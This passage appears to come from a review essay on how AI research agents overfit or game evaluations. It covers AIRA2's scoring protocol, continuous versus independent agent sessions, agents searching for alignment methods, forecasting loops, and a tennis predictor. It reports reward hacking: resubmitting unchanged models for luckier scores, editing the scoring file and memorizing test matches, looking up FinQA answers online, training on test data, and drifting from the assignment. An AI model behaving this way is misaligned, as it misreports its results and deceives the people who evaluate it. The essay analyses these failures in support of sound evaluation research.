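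The result is then scored on the competition's own test set. A fifth of the agent's labeled data goes unused for training, because AIRA2 does not retrain the chosen model on all the labeled data at the end.

The Amazon researchers' ordinary runs had most of the same safeguards. The main addition in AIRA2 is the separate set for the final choice.

### What happened without the protocol

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the protocol by comparing runs of AIRA2 with and without it. They ran AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions, normally three times each, for up to 72 hours on eight GPUs. In the runs without the protocol, agents went back to choosing their own splits and reporting their own scores. They measured performance by percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants that the agent would have beaten.

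According to the paper's discussion of this experiment, the protocol was worth 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The main results table implies somewhat larger effects:

| Scoring | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 protocol | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but either version is large compared with the standard errors of about four points per entry. With the protocol, the program AIRA2 submitted scored only about four points below the one with the best test score, and part of that gap must be luck on the test set.

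The researchers conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorized data, caused the "overfitting" in earlier work. First, test performance kept improving as the search went on. If agents had been fitting chance patterns in the search data, it should have declined, at least when those data also decided the final choice. Second, making the final choice with the search data worked almost as well as making it with data the search had never used. The researchers add that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

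This is good evidence that AIRA2's agents did little memorizing, but it shows less clearly what went wrong in the older agents. The experiment removed fixed splits, hidden labels, outside scoring and the separate selection set all at once. The separate set seems to have mattered little, but any of the other three could account for the improvement. Some of what the researchers call noise may have been gaming, since an agent that reports its own score can easily raise it.

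The decline they set out to explain is also hard to see in their own table. Without the protocol, the percentile rank fell by half a point between 24 and 72 hours, and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. The clearer result is that the self-scoring agents stopped improving while the others kept improving.

AIRA2 supports the Amazon study's observation that agents can search for a long time on one hidden validation set without much adaptive overfitting. It doesn't test the compression explanation, because nobody measured how short the strategies were. Some look longer than those in the Amazon study. In a contest on labeling museum artworks, the agent combined two large image networks and used a grid search to set their relative weights and the thresholds for each decision. Compressing programs like that into 32 tokens would be a harder test of the explanation than compressing recipes for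 ten-minute training runs.

### Independent attempts and one long session

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), a paper from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, compared agents that spent 24 hours on one continuous effort with agents that split the 24 hours among several separate efforts. All the agents in this comparison used the same language model, GLM 5.2, and were tested on 29 MLE-bench competitions.

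In the continuous version, one agent worked in a single session for the whole day and could submit as many programs as it liked. In the independent version, each attempt had up to six hours and knew nothing of the others. Three further versions let each new attempt build on an earlier one. The figures are percentile ranks:

| How the agent spent 24 hours | Chosen by validation score | Best by test score | Selection gap |
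|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Each attempt builds on the latest | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Each attempt builds on the best | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| A rule balances good scores and exploration | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The continuous session and the independent attempts produced equally good programs. The independent attempts ended up five points lower because their validation scores were a poor guide to which program to submit. The 95% intervals for the selection gap do not overlap: 0.8 to 3.2 for the continuous session and 4.3 to 9.6 for the independent attempts.

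The continuous session had the smallest gap between validation and test scores, even though it was the most adaptive method. An agent in a continuous session learns from every score it sees, while an agent making an independent attempt learns nothing from the other attempts. If adaptive reuse were the main danger, the continuous session should have had a larger gap than the independent attempts.

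Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that scores from independent attempts are not comparable, because each attempt chooses its own validation examples. An agent working in one session tends to keep the same examples throughout. Suppose one spam filter is 90% accurate, another is 91%, and they disagree on 4% of messages. If both are tested on the same 1,000 messages, the worse filter will score higher about 6% of the time. If each is tested on a different 1,000, that rises to about 22%, because one set may be easier than the other.

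The authors have not tested this hypothesis. Another possibility is that one session produces many variations on the same program, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Rescoring all the independent attempts on one common set of examples would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap nearly disappeared, it would mean that the different splits had caused most of it.

They tried some remedies in 12-hour runs of independent attempts. Giving every attempt the same hidden validation set reduced the selection gap only from 5.4 to 4.5 points, with widely overlapping intervals. Starting every attempt from one shared baseline program, with a common validation method, reduced it to 2.0. But the best programs also got worse, and the submitted ones ranked slightly lower, at 61.2 instead of 62.6. A small selection gap therefore doesn't prove that an agent is good, and an agent that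 writes only one program has no gap.

The hidden validation set helped much less here than the AIRA2 protocol did at Meta. One likely reason is that AIRA2 uses scores throughout its search, so one false score can misdirect many later experiments, while with independent attempts it can affect only the final choice. GLM 5.2 may also write more reliable validation code than Gemini 3.0, the model in Meta's experiment, so outside scoring would have fewer errors to correct.

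These results fit the Amazon finding that repeated feedback does little harm, but most of the selection gap seems to come from comparing solutions scored on different examples. Compression doesn't address this problem, because the comparison is just as hard for short solutions as for long ones.

### Alignment methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on agents that looked for ways to make language models behave better. The research came from Anthropic and its fellowship program. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

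For each behavior, five agents shared their results and proposed between 44 and 221 training methods in total. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to retrain a small language model. Separate software then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and saw the scores, but not the test questions.

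For all ten behaviors, the top method also beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark that the agents were never told about. Because the researchers then used these held-out scores to pick one method per behavior for further tests, the most independent evidence comes from a later check with Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behavior in conversation. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every behavior and conversation length, and the improvement carried over to larger models.

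This was a harder test than the Amazon holdout sets, which came from the same source as the validation data. A different benchmark has different questions, often in a different format. But beating an untrained model shows only that some of the improvement was real. The authors acknowledge that the winning score is too high because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

Some agents exploited that noise on purpose. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. Submitting the same model ten times would raise the best score by about 1.5 standard deviations of the scoring noise. Resubmitting adds almost nothing to the description of the method, so compression would not reveal it, though a single new evaluation probably would. Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three on its leaderboard,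 and it was a rerun of a method that already worked.

The agents' methods fit the compression account fairly well, because most relied on well-known techniques that take only a few words to name. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. But the methods became more complicated over the course of a run, and nobody tried to reproduce them from short prompts.

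One experiment points to a limit of the compression explanation. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize to others. A short recipe can suit one kind of question without making the model better in general, as on Chatbot Arena. Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided this by requiring progress on several benchmarks at once.

### Economic forecasts scored on 65 dates

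Economists have much less data to search on. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adapted autoresearch to a forecasting problem at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The agent, Claude Code, looked for the best way to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro area economic growth. A simple average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat.

Three independent searches ran 661 experiments in total and scored each one on the same 65 quarters, ending in 2016. Only after the searches had finished did Shin assemble data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 and score the final methods on them. The table gives each method's typical error divided by that of the simple average, so anything below 1 is an improvement:

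| Search | Experiments | Search data | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Two of the three methods still beat the simple average on later data. Search 2 beat it by 19%, down from 49% on the search data, while Search 3 went from 19% better than the average to 9% worse. With only 36 quarters, neither of the two improvements over the average is statistically significant.

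The pandemic, which fell in the later years, may have contributed to the decline along with overfitting. Methods from an earlier study that no agent had worked on also lost part of their advantage, with the best going from 0.916 to 0.974. But the pandemic can't explain why Search 3 failed, because its results look even worse when 2020 is left out.

With only sixty-five dates, a short description offers little protection against overfitting. Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply, because the errors have no upper limit and neighboring quarters are related. Even if it did, it would allow a gap of 17 points for a single method chosen in advance. The forecasting results are therefore compatible with the compression account, which guarantees little when data are scarce.

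Shin also found that the agents drifted from their assignment, which was to find a better way to tune one particular method without combining it with others. Search 2, the most successful, ended up with a different kind of combination, based on ranking the forecasters. Search 3 stayed closest to the assignment and did worst on new data. The drift was visible in the complete log of experiments, but couldn't have been detected from good holdout scores.

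### A tennis predictor that fitted its test matches

*How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation* (Oak, 2026) is one developer's unusually clear first-person account of a loop that went wrong. Oak set up an autoresearch-style loop to predict the winners of tennis matches. The model trained on about 245,000 past matches, and the loop kept any change that improved the model's score on 942 recent ones. The score was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

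The first 11 iterations raised the score from 0.7454 to 0.7609 with sensible changes, such as separate settings for the men's and women's tours. Then progress stalled, and the agents began to add special models for individual tournaments, and later fixed adjustments to the predictions for specific tournament rounds. One adjustment strongly changed the predictions for the Dubai quarterfinals, and another covered perhaps two matches in Adelaide. By iteration 33, there were 122 of these adjustments and the score had reached 0.8523.

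Oak became suspicious, reverted the changes and moved the scoring code into a file the agents could not edit. The score fell to 0.7449, slightly below where it had started. About 200 more iterations brought it to 0.7611.

Even the early progress is uncertain, because the score on 942 matches has a standard error of roughly 0.017, about as large as the whole gain from the first 11 iterations. Comparing models on the same matches cancels some of that noise, but Oak had no separate holdout set to confirm the gain.

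Oak describes the agents as rewriting the referee, because they could edit the file containing the scoring function. The code in the post suggests something closer to memorization, since the adjustments changed the model's predictions, which the loop then seems to have scored correctly. If so, protecting the scoring file would not stop an agent from putting the same adjustments back into the model. A separate holdout set, which Oak also recommends, would expose them.

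Compression should remove this kind of false gain. A 32-token prompt has room to mention separate settings for men and women, but not to list 122 tournaments, rounds and adjustments. A reproducer working from that prompt would have lost most of the jump to 0.8523.

Relying on agents to choose short strategies is also risky, because Oak's agents did so only while easy improvements remained. The loop rewarded any increase in the score, and once general ideas about tennis stopped raising it, the agents raised it by using details of the test matches. The Amazon searches may have ended before their agents reached that point, or the larger validation sets may have meant that such details raised the score less.

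### Shortcuts that fit into a short prompt

Some ways of cheating are very easy to describe. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine learning research. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of them, but when the researchers read the code behind those 11 results, they found only six without problems.

The worst case was FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the public dataset and built a table that matched each test question to its answer. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best published method. On another language task, all three runs that beat the record had trained on examples that AIRS-Bench used for testing.

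When the answers are on the internet, neither hiding the labels nor requiring a short prompt prevents an agent from looking them up. "Download FinQA and look up the answers" is about ten tokens long, and a reproducer with internet access could follow it and get the same perfect score. The reproducers in Amazon's stress test were isolated, so they could not.

Access to a website with the answers violates Theorem 1's condition on the decoder, as does contamination of the language model. A holdout set from the same public dataset would not reveal the problem, since the agent could look up those answers too. Meta's researchers found it by reading the code.
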